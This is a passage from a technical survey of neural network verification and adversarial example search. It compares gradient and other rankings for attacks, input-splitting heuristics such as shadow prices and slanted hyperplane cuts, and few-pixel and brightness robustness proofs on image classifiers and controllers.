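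The experiment supports IntelliFeature over DLV's rule when the search is limited to a few dimensions, at least on the traffic signs. It does not compare either rule with a random order or a gradient ranking, so it cannot show whether either is good in absolute terms.

### Test points in place of a region

These searches found counterexamples so often that Smith proposed looking for them before attempting a proof. This method, called refutation-based abstraction, replaces a region with a small set of test points chosen as likely to be adversarial. If the network misclassifies any of them, the region is unsafe; otherwise, its status is unknown. An over-approximation, by contrast, can prove a region safe but not unsafe.

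In Smith's framework, a verifier first tries to decide whether the whole region is safe. If the region is too large, the framework splits it, tests points in each part, and puts the parts without a known counterexample back in the queue. The verifier checks every valid input in a region, but only if there are no more than about 10,000 of them. A region in which 14 pixels can each take two values has 16,384 valid inputs, so this verifier can prove only tiny regions safe.

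The framework does not stop at one counterexample but tries to find as many as possible, spread widely through the region, so that developers can use them for further training. FGSM is poorly suited to this. From a given starting point, it always moves in the same direction, and only the size of the step can vary. Smith therefore developed the randomized fast gradient sign method (RFGSM), which follows the gradient in the top-ranked dimensions and moves the others at random:

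x′ = x + ε ⊙ [sign(∇L(x, y)) ⊙ M + R ⊙ (1 − M)].

Here ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and ε may differ between dimensions. M has a 1 for each top-ranked dimension and a 0 for the rest, and each entry of R is randomly +1 or −1. The balance factor is the share of dimensions that follow the gradient. A balance factor of 1 gives ordinary FGSM, and a factor of 0 moves every dimension at random. After the step, the method rounds each value to one that a real input can have, such as a whole-number colour value. RFGSM differs from the similarly named R+FGSM attack of Tramèr and colleagues, which uses no ranking.

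The earlier four-dimensional input has gradient (0.02, −0.6, 0.1, 0.3). With a step of 0.1, a balance factor of 0.5 and the gradient ranking, dimensions 2 and 4 follow the gradient, so dimension 2 falls by 0.1 and dimension 4 rises by 0.1. Dimensions 1 and 3 move at random, which gives four possible test points, compared with one for FGSM. If the loss were linear, FGSM would raise it by 0.102 and RFGSM by 0.09 on average. The average rise would be 0.07 with IntelliFeature's order (2, then 3) and only 0.012 with DLV's order (3, then 1).

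For a linear loss, the gradient ranking raises the average loss at least as much as any other order, because it confines the random moves to the dimensions where they do the least harm. The gradient ranking should therefore have some advantage in RFGSM, but this advantage may not carry over to a search such as DLV's, which tries both directions in each chosen dimension.

### Five-minute trials

Smith ran the whole framework for five minutes with each of three rankings. The table gives the number of adversarial examples found.

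| Ranking | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 70 | 1,366 | 12 |
| IntelliFeature | 117 | 2,969 | 5 |
| Gradient | 1,077 | 63,958 | 98,989 |
| Balance factor | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Radius | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.012 |

The gradient ranking found at least 15 times as many adversarial examples as random order on every dataset. The size of the gap on CIFAR-10 deserves some caution, because Smith also writes that small, mostly random changes often fooled that network, which is hard to reconcile with random order finding only 12 examples in five minutes. Each run explores the region around one starting image, so 98,989 adversarial examples can all be variants of a single picture, and the count does not measure how many images are vulnerable.

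IntelliFeature found about twice as many adversarial examples as random order on two datasets and fewer on the third. Success rates measured outside the framework were similar for the two, except on digits, where IntelliFeature's stayed higher when few dimensions followed the gradient. IntelliFeature, which had outperformed DLV's rule, thus had little advantage over random order in RFGSM. This is consistent with the earlier comparison, because choosing five dimensions to search thoroughly is a different task from deciding which half should follow the gradient.

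All of this evidence concerns falsification, since the reported results count unverified regions, unsafe regions and adversarial examples, but not regions proved safe. Smith identifies the exhaustive verifier as the main bottleneck, reports that the highest success rate observed for RFGSM was about 80%, and acknowledges that training on the examples found does not guarantee robustness. The three networks tested were ordinary image classifiers of their time, and none was trained to resist attacks.

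### Later tests of gradient rankings

More recent work tests these rankings on networks that are much harder to fool, mostly with sparse attacks, which may change only a few pixels but can set them to any value. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measures how well a gradient ranking predicts the effect of changing each pixel. The experiment stopped a search partway through, on images that were not yet misclassified. For every unchanged pixel, it compared the predicted fall in the margin with the actual fall when the pixel was set to an extreme value chosen using the gradient. It made the same comparison for undoing each change already made.

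The table gives the rank correlations after almost 1,000 steps. A value of 1 means the predicted and actual orders agree, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. ImageNet is a collection of larger photographs.

| Networks | Which pixel to change next | Which change to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Nine robust CIFAR-10 networks | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.44 |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 0.00 | 0.14 |
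| Two CIFAR-10 networks trained on sparse attacks | −0.24 and −0.17 | −0.15 and −0.14 |
| Four robust ImageNet networks | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network | −0.17 | 0.43 |

The ranking of new pixels was therefore weak at best. On two of the robust ImageNet networks, the gradient predicted that changing pixels in the top 0.1% would lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 each, but the changes raised it by 0.02 to 0.05. The pixels with the largest gradients were also those where the network behaved least linearly. The ranking was more useful on one of the robust CIFAR-10 networks, where the top 0.1% lowered the margin by an average of 0.07, compared with a predicted 0.46. These are hard cases, because the search had already made progress without finding an adversarial example. Gradient-guided proposals had a larger advantage over random ones earlier in the search.

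The size of the change explains much of the error. For a smooth function, the predicted effect shrinks in proportion to the change, while the bound on the error shrinks with the square of the change. ReLU networks are only piecewise smooth, so this is a rough guide, but it suggests why a gradient ranking could work well at Smith's radius of 0.012 and poorly when pixels jump from one extreme to the other.

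Following a fixed order worked badly. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares several attacks on the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, each changing at most 20 pixels per image. The last column gives the share of images still classified correctly after the attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Attack | How it chooses pixels | Still correct |
|---|---|---|
| GreedyPixel | In a gradient order fixed at the original image | 48% to 69% |
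| σ-zero | By minimising a smooth substitute for the number of changed pixels | 19% to 37% |
| PGD₀ | By gradient steps, each cut back to the allowed number of pixels | 15% to 30% |
| Sparse-RS | By random swaps, keeping only those that help | 6% to 18% |
| GRS | By swaps weighted towards the gradient ranking, keeping only those that help | 3% to 12% |

Sparse-RS does not use the gradient, yet it did far better than GreedyPixel. The limit of 20 pixels puts GreedyPixel at a disadvantage, because it could otherwise continue further down its list, but a ranking has to put the right pixels first when only a few can be changed. DLV's rule and IntelliFeature also fix their order in advance, whereas JSMA recomputes its map after every change.

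Some attacks avoid an explicit ranking. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses a smooth substitute for the number of changed pixels or groups of pixels, so the attack can optimise which ones to change and by how much together. Under mild conditions, the attack is guaranteed to converge to a stationary point, where small adjustments bring no further improvement, but an adversarial example with fewer changes may exist elsewhere.

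GRS (Gradient-guided Random Search), the method proposed in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, uses the ranking to set the probability of picking each pixel. It starts with the full number of changed pixels and repeatedly swaps some of them for others. It picks each pixel with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the number of standard deviations by which the pixel's score exceeds the average. A pixel four standard deviations above the average is 2.7 times as likely to be picked as an average one with T = 4, and 55 times as likely with T = 1. GRS uses T = 4 to choose new pixels and T = 1 to choose which changes to undo, where the ranking is often more reliable. It runs the network to test each swap and keeps the swap only if it helped. It does not propose the same pixel again until it has accepted a swap.

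Following the ranking too closely made the attack less effective than choosing pixels at random. On 500 images used to tune the method, two robust ImageNet networks still correctly classified 13.0% and 11.0% of the images when the attack chose new pixels with T = 1, compared with 8.8% and 8.0% when it chose them at random and 7.4% and 7.8% with T = 4.

The ranking helped the attack a little, even when used loosely. In an earlier version of GRS, replacing both rankings with random choices raised the share of images still classified correctly by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points in five CIFAR-10 tests. Choosing the new pixel values at random, instead of by the sign of the gradient, raised it by 0.9 to 2.5 points. Accepting every swap in GRS, whether or not it helped, raised it by 11.5 to 29.2 points. The sign of the gradient therefore helped more than its size, and checking each change on the network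 helped far more than either.

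## Ranking input dimensions to split the region in a proof

A ranking that helps an attack find counterexamples quickly may work poorly for a proof. An attack succeeds by changing the dimensions that lower the margin. In input splitting, the verifier cuts the region in half across one dimension, and the best dimension to cut is the one that most tightens the bounds on the two halves. This may not be the dimension that moves the output most. As with attacks, a poor ranking slows the verifier but cannot make the answer wrong.

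A verifier could find the best cut by trying every dimension. That takes two bound computations per dimension, or 10 for an ACAS Xu network and 1,568 for an image of a handwritten digit, repeated for every box. A scoring rule lets the verifier choose a dimension without trying them all.

### Four bounds on the example network

With c = 2.3, the best linear bound on the whole square is x2 + 0.8. Its minimum is −0.2, so the verifier has to split the square. By two obvious measures, x2 looks like the better dimension to split. The margin has slope 0 in x1 and slope 2 in x2 where both neurons are on, and the linear bound has coefficient 0 for x1 and 1 for x2.

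Yet cutting x1 proves the property immediately, and cutting x2 does not. Take the half where x1 lies between 0 and 1. Both sums now range from −1 to 3, so the upper line for the second neuron becomes 0.75·z2 + 0.75, and the margin is at least

α·(2·x1 + x2) − 0.75·(2·x1 − x2) − 0.75 + 2.3 = (2α − 1.5)·x1 + (α + 0.75)·x2 + 1.55.

The best slope is α = 0.75. It leaves 1.5·x2 + 1.55, whose minimum is 0.05. The same calculation gives the bounds for the other three halves.

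| Half of the square | Range of 2·x1 + x2 | Range of 2·x1 − x2 | Best slope α | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 from 0 to 1 | −1 to 3 | −1 to 3 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| x1 from −1 to 0 | −3 to 1 | −3 to 1 | 0 | 1.3 |
| x2 from 0 to 1 | −2 to 3 | −3 to 2 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| x2 from −1 to 0 | −3 to 2 | −2 to 3 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

The bound is loose because the second neuron's upper line lies up to 1.5 above ReLU on the whole square. This gap depends on the range of the neuron's sum, in which x1 has weight 2 and x2 has weight 1. Cutting x1 shortens the range from 6 to 4 and reduces the largest gap to 0.75, while cutting x2 shortens the range only to 5 and leaves a gap of 1.2. So x1 strongly affects the quality of the bound, even though its two contributions to the linear bound cancel.

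A rule that chooses dimensions by their coefficients can choose the wrong one repeatedly. After the first cut of x2, the best bound on the lower half is 1.2·x2 + 1.1, again without x1, so the rule cuts x2 again. It needs three cuts and four boxes to complete the proof, whereas cutting x1 takes one cut and two boxes. With c = 2.2, the property still holds, but the rule would never finish, because the bound on the strip next to x2 = −1 stays below −0.05 however thin the strip becomes. Real verifiers find the best slopes only approximately, which leaves x1 with a small coefficient, so they would eventually cut x1.

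### Rules based on width and influence

The simplest rule cuts the longest edge, the dimension with the largest width uᵢ − lᵢ, where lᵢ and uᵢ are the ends of its range in the current box. The rule ignores the network, but it ensures that every dimension is eventually cut. The inputs need comparable scales. For example, one ACAS Xu property lets the distance vary over 60,760 feet and an angle over 6.28 radians, so without rescaling, the rule would cut the distance 14 times before it first cut the angle.

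ReluVal, a verifier from 2018, multiplies the width by a bound on the gradient:

score = Uᵢ · (uᵢ − lᵢ).

Uᵢ is an upper limit on how steeply any output can change with dimension i anywhere in the box. To compute it, the verifier works backwards through the weights and lets the slope of each unstable neuron be either 0 or 1. In the example, the margin's slope in x1 lies between −2 and 2, and its slope in x2 lies between 0 and 2. Both dimensions therefore have U = 2 and a score of 4, so they tie under this rule.

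Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices*, give two reasons why this score can mislead. The limit Uᵢ may be far above any slope that actually occurs, or the network may reach it only in a tiny part of the box.

α,β-CROWN offers the longest-edge rule and another called smart branching, which Li and colleagues define using the linear lower bound that the verifier has just computed. If aᵢ is the coefficient of dimension i in that bound, then

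score = |aᵢ| · (uᵢ − lᵢ).

The score takes almost no extra computation, since the coefficients are already available. If the linear bound stays the same after the cut, the minimum rises by half the score in one half and does not change in the other, which still contains the worst corner. The score therefore predicts the gain in the easier half. Any gain in the harder half has to come from recomputing the relaxation on a smaller box, and the score does not estimate that gain. In the example, x1 scores 0 and x2 scores 2. Li and colleagues often prefer smart branching to the longest edge in practice, but they note that it does not always help.

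*ReCIPH* (Relational Coefficients for Input Partitioning Heuristic, 2022) describes a similar rule, which the verifier PyRAT uses. According to Koller and colleagues, the rule ranks input dimensions by the size of their coefficients in the linear relaxation. In tests that included ACAS Xu and an industrial network, it reduced the number of subproblems by as much as one to two orders of magnitude and outperformed gradient-based rules. It is intended for networks with few inputs.

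### Rules that estimate the tightening

Rubies-Royo and colleagues reasoned that the looseness comes from the unstable neurons, so a rule should estimate how much a cut will narrow their ranges. Their verifier computes those ranges with linear programs that include the edges of the box as constraints. When a solver finds an optimum, it also returns a shadow price for each constraint, which is the rate at which the optimum changes as the constraint moves. In the example, the maximum of 2·x1 + x2 is 3, and the shadow prices are 2 for the upper edge of x1 and 1 for the upper edge of x2. Moving the upper edge of x1 from 1 to 0 therefore lowers the maximum by 2, to 1.

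In deeper layers, moving an edge also changes the relaxation of earlier neurons. The method carries these effects forward layer by layer and estimates the new range [l′, u′] of every hidden neuron after a cut. The score of a dimension is

L = the sum over hidden neurons of max(0, u′) · max(0, −l′),

and the verifier cuts the dimension with the lowest score. A neuron that becomes stable adds nothing to the sum. In the example, both sums have the range −3 to 1 once the upper edge of x1 moves to 0, which gives L = 3 + 3 = 6. Moving the edge of x2 instead gives L = 6 + 6 = 12, so the rule correctly chooses x1. One weakness is that the sum treats all hidden neurons alike, including those that hardly affect the output.

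Rubies-Royo and colleagues compared this rule with the gradient rule from ReluVal on the ten standard ACAS Xu properties, with a limit of three hours per network. The table omits properties 6 and 7, on which at least one rule ran out of time.

| Property | Networks | Boxes, gradient rule | Boxes, shadow prices | Time relative to gradient rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 5,241 | 4,541 | 0.87 |
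| 2 (solved by both) | 30 | 799 | 553 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 42 | 464 | 164 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 42 | 84 | 82 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 1 | 491 | 369 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 1 | 95 | 245 | 1.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 947 | 737 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 1 | 105 | 63 | 0.77 |

Shadow prices also reduced the timeouts on property 2 from four to two. With shadow prices, the verifier settled property 6 using 1,210 boxes, while with the gradient rule it ran out of time after more than 1,808. It could not settle property 7 with either rule. The gain was large only on property 3, and more often shadow prices saved about a tenth to a quarter of the time. They did worse on property 8, but that property is false for the one network tested, so the number of boxes also depends on which half the verifier visits first.

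The shadow prices themselves take little extra time, but only if the verifier solves linear programs anyway. Verifiers that use fast bound propagation do not have them. CORA, the zonotope-based tool of Koller and colleagues, obtains a similar estimate by differentiation. It measures the size of the output zonotope by the square root of the sum of its squared generator entries, written ‖Y‖. The score of an input dimension with half-width rᵢ is

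score = rᵢ · ∂‖Y‖/∂rᵢ.

This derivative reflects how the half-width affects both the relaxation and the output. In the example, ‖Y‖ = √(r2² + (2·r1 + r2)²/8), where the second term comes from the gaps at the two unstable neurons. x1 now scores 0.51 instead of zero, and x2 scores 0.94, so the rule still chooses x2.

CORA scores unstable neurons in the same way, using the size of their relaxation error instead of the half-width, and splits whichever input or neuron has the highest score. Both neurons in the example score 0.39, so the rule would split x2 before the second neuron, although splitting that neuron would finish the proof.

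Koller and colleagues compared their score with one based on the ordinary gradient at the centre of the box. The table gives averages per problem for ACAS Xu and for safenlp, a set of sentence classifiers.

| Benchmark | Rule | Solved | Subproblems | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Gradient at the centre | 98.4% | 8,581 | 1.8 |
| ACAS Xu | Enclosure gradient | 99.5% | 620 | 0.8 |
| safenlp | Gradient at the centre | 87.4% | 6,334 | 0.4 |
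| safenlp | Enclosure gradient | 89.2% | 1,478 | 0.3 |

On ACAS Xu, the number of subproblems fell by a factor of nearly 14, but the average time only halved. A GPU processes many subproblems together, so time does not fall in proportion to their number. The longest run improved more, from 85.2 to 15.1 seconds.

The next table collects the scores for the example network, where only the shadow-price rule picks the better cut.

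| Rule | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | First cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest edge | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Gradient limit times width | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| Smart branching | 0 | 2 | x2 |
| Shadow prices (lowest wins) | 6 | 12 | x1 |
| Enclosure gradient | 0.51 | 0.94 | x2 |

Neither the results from one tiny network nor the published tests are enough to determine which rule is best. Each published test compares a new rule with an older gradient rule, but the tests use different verifiers, so the sizes of their gains are not comparable.

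A verifier that runs on several processors also benefits from splits that produce equally hard subproblems. In *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020) give an example in which one split produces subproblems that take 10 and 300 seconds, and another produces subproblems that take 150 and 160. Both total 310 seconds, but two processors working in parallel need 300 seconds to finish the first pair and 160 to finish the second.

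### Cuts along a slanted line

All these rules choose among cuts parallel to an axis, although the line along which a neuron switches on or off is usually slanted. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, show the problem with a network that computes the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1 as

max(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x).

The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1. The second neuron switches along the diagonal x = y, which runs through every square at the corner (1, 1), however small, so the neuron stays unstable there. For a square with side w, the upper bound on the output is 1 + w/2, so cutting x and y never completes the proof. This is an extreme case because the limit is exactly the maximum output. If the limit were 1.01, squares with sides of 1/64 would be small enough.

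A single cut along the diagonal solves the problem. On one side the output is y, on the other it is x, and neither exceeds 1. With more than two inputs, such a cut follows a hyperplane, the equivalent of a line in higher dimensions. The tool by Hjort and Rezine, called DCut, finds its cuts as follows:

1. It propagates bounds through the network, which gives each neuron a lower and an upper limit in the form of linear functions of the inputs.
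2. If these bounds do not prove the property, it tests a point in the region. If that point is not a counterexample, it chooses an unstable neuron using a score based on the neurons' bounds and weights.
3. It creates one part of the region where the neuron's lower function is at least zero, so that the neuron is on, and another where the upper function is at most zero, so that it is off. If the two functions differ, a third part may remain between them.
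4. It rotates the coordinates so that one axis is perpendicular to the cut, uses small linear programs to enclose each part in a box in the new coordinates, and starts again. It keeps the neuron ranges that it has already established.

This is close to neuron splitting. In the example network, cutting along 2·x1 = x2 creates the same two cases as splitting the second neuron. Unlike neuron splitting, DCut also turns the condition into a smaller input region, which ordinary bound propagation can use. Its linear programs involve only the inputs and the cuts made so far, not the whole network. DCut is not guaranteed to terminate in general.

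Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal on ACAS Xu. DCut needed fewer subproblems in 93.53% of cases, and sometimes far fewer. One proof took 64 verified subproblems with DCut and 33,000 with ReluVal. But DCut was faster in only 11.58% of cases, because it spent time solving linear programs. DCut also uses a linear relaxation from a later tool, Neurify, so the cuts may not explain the whole reduction in subproblems.

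The input refinement in CORA shows the same trade-off on networks with very few inputs. On a benchmark with two input dimensions, it reduced the average number of subproblems from 118 to 111 but raised the average time from 18.7 to 36.1 seconds. A method that needs more computation per box is worthwhile only if it eliminates many boxes. Hjort and Rezine suspect that slanted cuts are most useful when correctness depends on a strong relationship between several inputs, and suggest using methods that need less computation in other cases.

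### Smith's partitioning trial

The verifiers above split a region to tighten bounds, whereas Smith split regions mainly to spread an attack, the partly random RFGSM, over them. Smith compared four ways of ranking the dimensions to split. The attack itself always used the gradient ranking, with a radius of 0.4 and 70% of the dimensions following the gradient. The table gives the number of adversarial examples found in five minutes.

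| Order of cuts | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widest dimension first | 12,160 | 113,822 | 251,722 |
| Random | 481 | 98,568 | 223,105 |
| Gradient | 20 | 932 | 7,394 |
| IntelliFeature | 16 | 3,623 | 7,145 |

The gradient order, which had worked best for choosing the dimensions that RFGSM should attack, was among the worst for choosing cuts. Smith attributes this to repeated cuts of the same few dimensions. Once a dimension's range is narrower than the step between two valid input values, RFGSM tends to produce points outside the region, and the framework falls back on random points, which succeed much less often. This happened almost immediately with the gradient and IntelliFeature orders, and both runs found all their adversarial examples in the first few seconds.

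Cutting the widest dimension first avoids this because a dimension that has just been halved is not cut again until the others have been. Random order also spreads the cuts, though it sometimes repeats a dimension. On traffic signs and CIFAR-10, it came within about 15% of the widest-first result. Smith gives only one figure for each setting, so these differences may be due to chance. The 25-fold gap on MNIST is less likely to be due to chance.

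The trial counted counterexamples, not proofs, so it does not show that widest-first is the best order for verification. The order could not have made much difference to proofs in this framework, because Smith's exhaustive verifier must check the same total number of inputs whichever dimension is cut. The order matters more for the verifiers in the earlier tests, because some cuts improve their bounds more than others. Repeatedly cutting the same dimension is a danger in proofs as well as in the search for counterexamples, and it delays the proof on the example network.

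### Controllers and images

Input splitting works well for controllers because they often have only a few inputs. Many properties of a control system involve the machine's physics as well as the network, so the verifier has to bound functions such as sines and products. The relaxation of a product tightens as the box shrinks, even though a product has no "on" and "off" states to split. For x·y with x and y between −1 and 1, the best linear lower bounds give −1 at the centre, where the product is 0. Halving either range reduces the largest gap between the product and its lower bounds from 1 to 0.5. Li and colleagues therefore use input splitting as the complete stage of α,β-CROWN for control problems. A GPU can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once.

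In some control problems, the goal is to find the range of states that a system can reach rather than to prove one property. The verifier then has to choose which box to cut as well as which dimension to cut it along. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) describes a method that first runs the network on random inputs. The method does not cut a box if its computed output range lies inside the range those runs reached, because cutting it cannot improve the overall result.

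In a feedback loop, the controller's output affects its next input. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, represent all the time steps as one large graph. Their algorithm, CLIPPER, can split a state coordinate at any step, not just at the start, and can also split neurons in the controller. Splitting a coordinate tightens the bounds on every part of the system's dynamics that depends on it at that step.

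Images have too many dimensions for this approach. Twenty rounds of cuts produce about a million boxes. For an ACAS Xu network, that is enough to divide each of the five inputs into 16 intervals. For a handwritten digit, each box has been cut only 20 times, so at least 764 of its 784 pixels still have their full range. If a first-layer neuron gives every input a weight of the same size, the 20 cuts shorten the range of its sum by 94% in the ACAS Xu network but by at most 1.3% in the digit classifier.

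Wu and colleagues measured the effect by adding input splitting to one version of Marabou and neuron splitting to another. Whenever a subproblem ran out of time, the program divided it into four and gave each part 50% more time. Both versions ran on eight processor cores, with a limit of one hour per problem. The last column gives the results for Marabou on a single core without this scheme. TinyTaxiNet estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image.

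| Benchmark | Inputs | Problems | Solved, input splitting | Solved, neuron splitting | Solved, single core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 180 | 175 | 170 | 141 |
| TinyTaxiNet | 128 or 2,048 | 200 | 144 | 181 | 175 |
| MNIST | 784 | 300 | 97 | 203 | 151 |

Input splitting was slightly better on ACAS Xu, but on both sets of image networks it solved fewer problems with eight cores than Marabou solved with one. Wu and colleagues report that this happens whichever rule is used to choose the dimension, because narrowing the range of a single pixel rarely makes any neuron stable. Neuron splitting fixes a neuron's state directly, however many pixels feed into it.

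## Reducing the number of dimensions to be verified

Dimension reduction lets only some input dimensions vary, or describes the change to the input with a few new coordinates. A proof then covers fewer inputs, so even a complete verifier can miss a counterexample. A ranking only changes the order in which a search or proof considers the dimensions, so a poor ranking slows a complete verifier but doesn't make it miss a counterexample. Smith calls IntelliFeature dimension reduction, although it only ranks dimensions.

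In the example network with c = 1.7, moving x1 alone from the original input (0, 0) leaves the margin at 1.7, and moving x2 alone keeps it at 0.7 or more, but moving both lowers it to −0.3. A verifier that varies only the top-ranked dimension will therefore find no counterexample, whichever dimension ranks first.

The loss affects only proofs, since any counterexample with some dimensions fixed also lies in the full region.

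### When a reduced proof covers the full region

A proof with some dimensions fixed extends to the full region if those dimensions have no effect on the margin there, or a small enough one. Suppose the lowest margin is m when only the chosen dimensions vary, and changing the others never lowers the margin by more than D. Then the margin on the full region is at least m − D, and the network is robust if m − D is positive.

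If x2 is held at zero in the example network, the margin stays at c as x1 varies, so m = c. The slope of the margin in x2 always lies between 0 and 2, and x2 moves by at most 1, so D = 2. The bound for the whole square is c − 2, which here is the exact minimum, and it proves robustness for c = 2.3. Holding x1 at zero instead gives m = c − 1. The slope in x1 lies between −2 and 2, so D is again 2 and the bound is only c − 3, no better than interval arithmetic.

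This correction is rarely enough for images, because the effects of the fixed pixels add up. If 700 fixed pixels could each lower the margin by 0.01, the margin with the remaining pixels would have to stay above 7. Most work on reduction therefore proves a property of a smaller set of changes, chosen because they matter in themselves, rather than of the full box.

### Changing only a few pixels

Few-pixel verification is meant to rule out sparse attacks, which change at most k pixels. The attacker chooses which pixels to change, so checking only the k top-ranked pixels is not enough. For five pixels of an MNIST digit, a proof has to cover all 2.4 × 10^12 choices. The example network with c = 1.7 is robust against an attacker who can change one input, since the two checks above cover both inputs.

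A proof that a network is robust when 50 particular pixels vary freely also covers every choice of five pixels from those 50, which is about 2.1 million choices. A covering design is a collection of equal-sized groups of pixels in which every choice of k pixels lies inside at least one group. For an image with seven pixels and k = 2, the groups 123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347 and 356 cover all 21 pairs. To cover every choice of five pixels from 784, a design with groups of 50 needs at least 1.15 million groups, and so at least 1.15 million proofs, which is about two million times fewer than checking each choice separately.

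The verifier Calzone builds on this idea. Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FocusBranch*, describe its procedure:

1. Cover all choices of k pixels with large groups.
2. For each group, let all its pixels vary freely and try to prove robustness with an incomplete verifier.
3. If the proof fails, cover the choices inside that group with smaller groups and try again.
4. If the proof fails for a group of exactly k pixels, solve that case exactly with mixed-integer programming.

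Large groups require fewer proofs, but each proof is more likely to fail. Calzone tests a sample of groups of each size and uses the success rates and times to predict which sequence of sizes is likely to be fastest. CoVerD, introduced in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024), also allows groups of different sizes in the first cover and chooses among several candidate covers by predicting how long each would take to verify. On average, CoVerD was 2.8 times as fast as Calzone for four pixels and 5.1 times as fast for five.

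Both tools lose some precision in step 2. Letting 50 pixels vary freely includes images in which all 50 have changed, although the attacker can change only five. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) shows how to compute the exact minimum of a linear function when at most k pixels change, by adding up the k largest reductions that single pixels can cause. Suppose three pixels can lower a linear bound by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and the attacker may change two. The exact reduction is 0.7, while letting all three vary gives 0.8. If 50 pixels can each lower the bound by 0.1 and the attacker may change five, the exact reduction is 0.5, while letting all 50 vary gives 5.

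They also tried a simpler convex shape around the few-pixel region. In high dimensions, its volume is almost the same as that of the smallest possible convex set. However, its bound is k times the largest single reduction. In the three-pixel example this gives 1.0, which is worse than the bound from letting every pixel vary, so volume is a poor guide to how tight a bound will be. Adding the exact bound to CoVerD made it 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks, with a geometric mean of 3.16.

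FocusBranch, the verifier by Deng and colleagues, can specify some of the pixels that may change and leave the others unrestricted, rather than requiring them all to lie in one group. One subproblem might allow changes to pixel 1 and up to four other pixels anywhere in the image. The 784 subproblems of this form together cover every choice of five pixels. If verification fails for one, FocusBranch specifies a second pixel, and so on, up to all five. It can also use covering designs, and it chooses its starting point for each image by testing a sample of subproblems.

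The table totals the results for 13 networks, most of them digit classifiers. The time limit was 30 minutes per image for all but the largest network. The candidates are correctly classified images with no known counterexample.

| Pixels that may change | Candidates | Proved by FocusBranch | Proved by CoVerD with the exact linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 | 950 |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 782 |
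| 5 | 740 | 641 | 375 |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 131 |

The original CoVerD proved only 100 of the 740 candidates for five pixels. Some of FocusBranch's advantage comes from processing subproblems in batches on a GPU, which the other tool in the table cannot do. The choice of subproblems also matters. On one network, FocusBranch proved 61 of 70 candidates, compared with 56 when it used only covering designs and 49 when it only named pixels one at a time.

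Counterexamples, as well as computing time, keep the number of pixels small. Among the 11 networks tested with five pixels, about 30% of the correctly classified images already had a known counterexample within that limit. Deng and colleagues tested their largest network and their only network for colour photographs with three pixels and ten images each, because the bounds were too loose for more.

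A proof of robustness to changes in a few pixels holds whichever pixels change and whatever values they take. It does not cover faint changes spread over the whole image, such as camera noise. A proof for a small L∞ box would cover those, but not large changes to a few pixels.

### Brightness, contrast and camera motion

Some changes to an image affect every pixel but depend on only one number. For example, a brightness change adds the same amount b to each pixel. An extra layer in front of the network can compute the changed image from b, so the verifier only has to vary b. On the example network, x1 = x2 = b, so the margin is c + 2b when b is positive and c otherwise. With c = 1.7, it never falls below 1.7. This proof holds for brightness changes but does not cover the counterexample (0.5, −1), which raises one input and lowers the other.

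Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, used this construction on a prototype from Airbus that recognises aircraft, vehicles and people in images of 32 by 32 pixels. For contrast, the added input c scales each pixel's distance from a fixed mean μ:

new value = μ + c · (old value − μ).

The scaling multiplies c by the pixel value, so one of the two has to stay constant. The construction therefore needs a separate network for each image and cannot combine contrast with noise. Brightness and noise combine easily, since both only add to the pixel values, but the verifier then has to vary 1,025 inputs.

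The classifier was much more vulnerable to noise than to brightness or contrast. This partly follows from the definitions, because shifting every pixel by 0.1 is one of the changes that noise of radius 0.1 allows, so no network can be more vulnerable to brightness than to noise of the same size. Elboher and colleagues still find the result somewhat reassuring, because engineers can partly reduce camera noise, whereas outdoor lighting is hard to predict. The proofs do not cover shadows, glare or other lighting changes that affect parts of the image differently.

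Camera motion also has few coordinates, at most three for position and three for angle. But a movement changes the pixels in a complicated way, and a verifier may have to replace this relation with a separate range for each pixel. The competition benchmark Metaroom, which concerns camera motion, has 5,376 effective inputs according to Ladner and colleagues, which equals the number of colour values in an image of 32 by 56 pixels. A proof over the pixel ranges is still valid for the movement if they contain every image the movement can produce, but it is harder to obtain because it must also cover many images that no movement could produce.

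Verification can also be slow when only a few coordinates vary. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (2022) reports that earlier methods could need several hours for one set of feature changes on a deep network. The paper proposes adaptively choosing where to split the ranges to find the largest set of feature changes that a verifier can certify.

### An image generator in front of the controller

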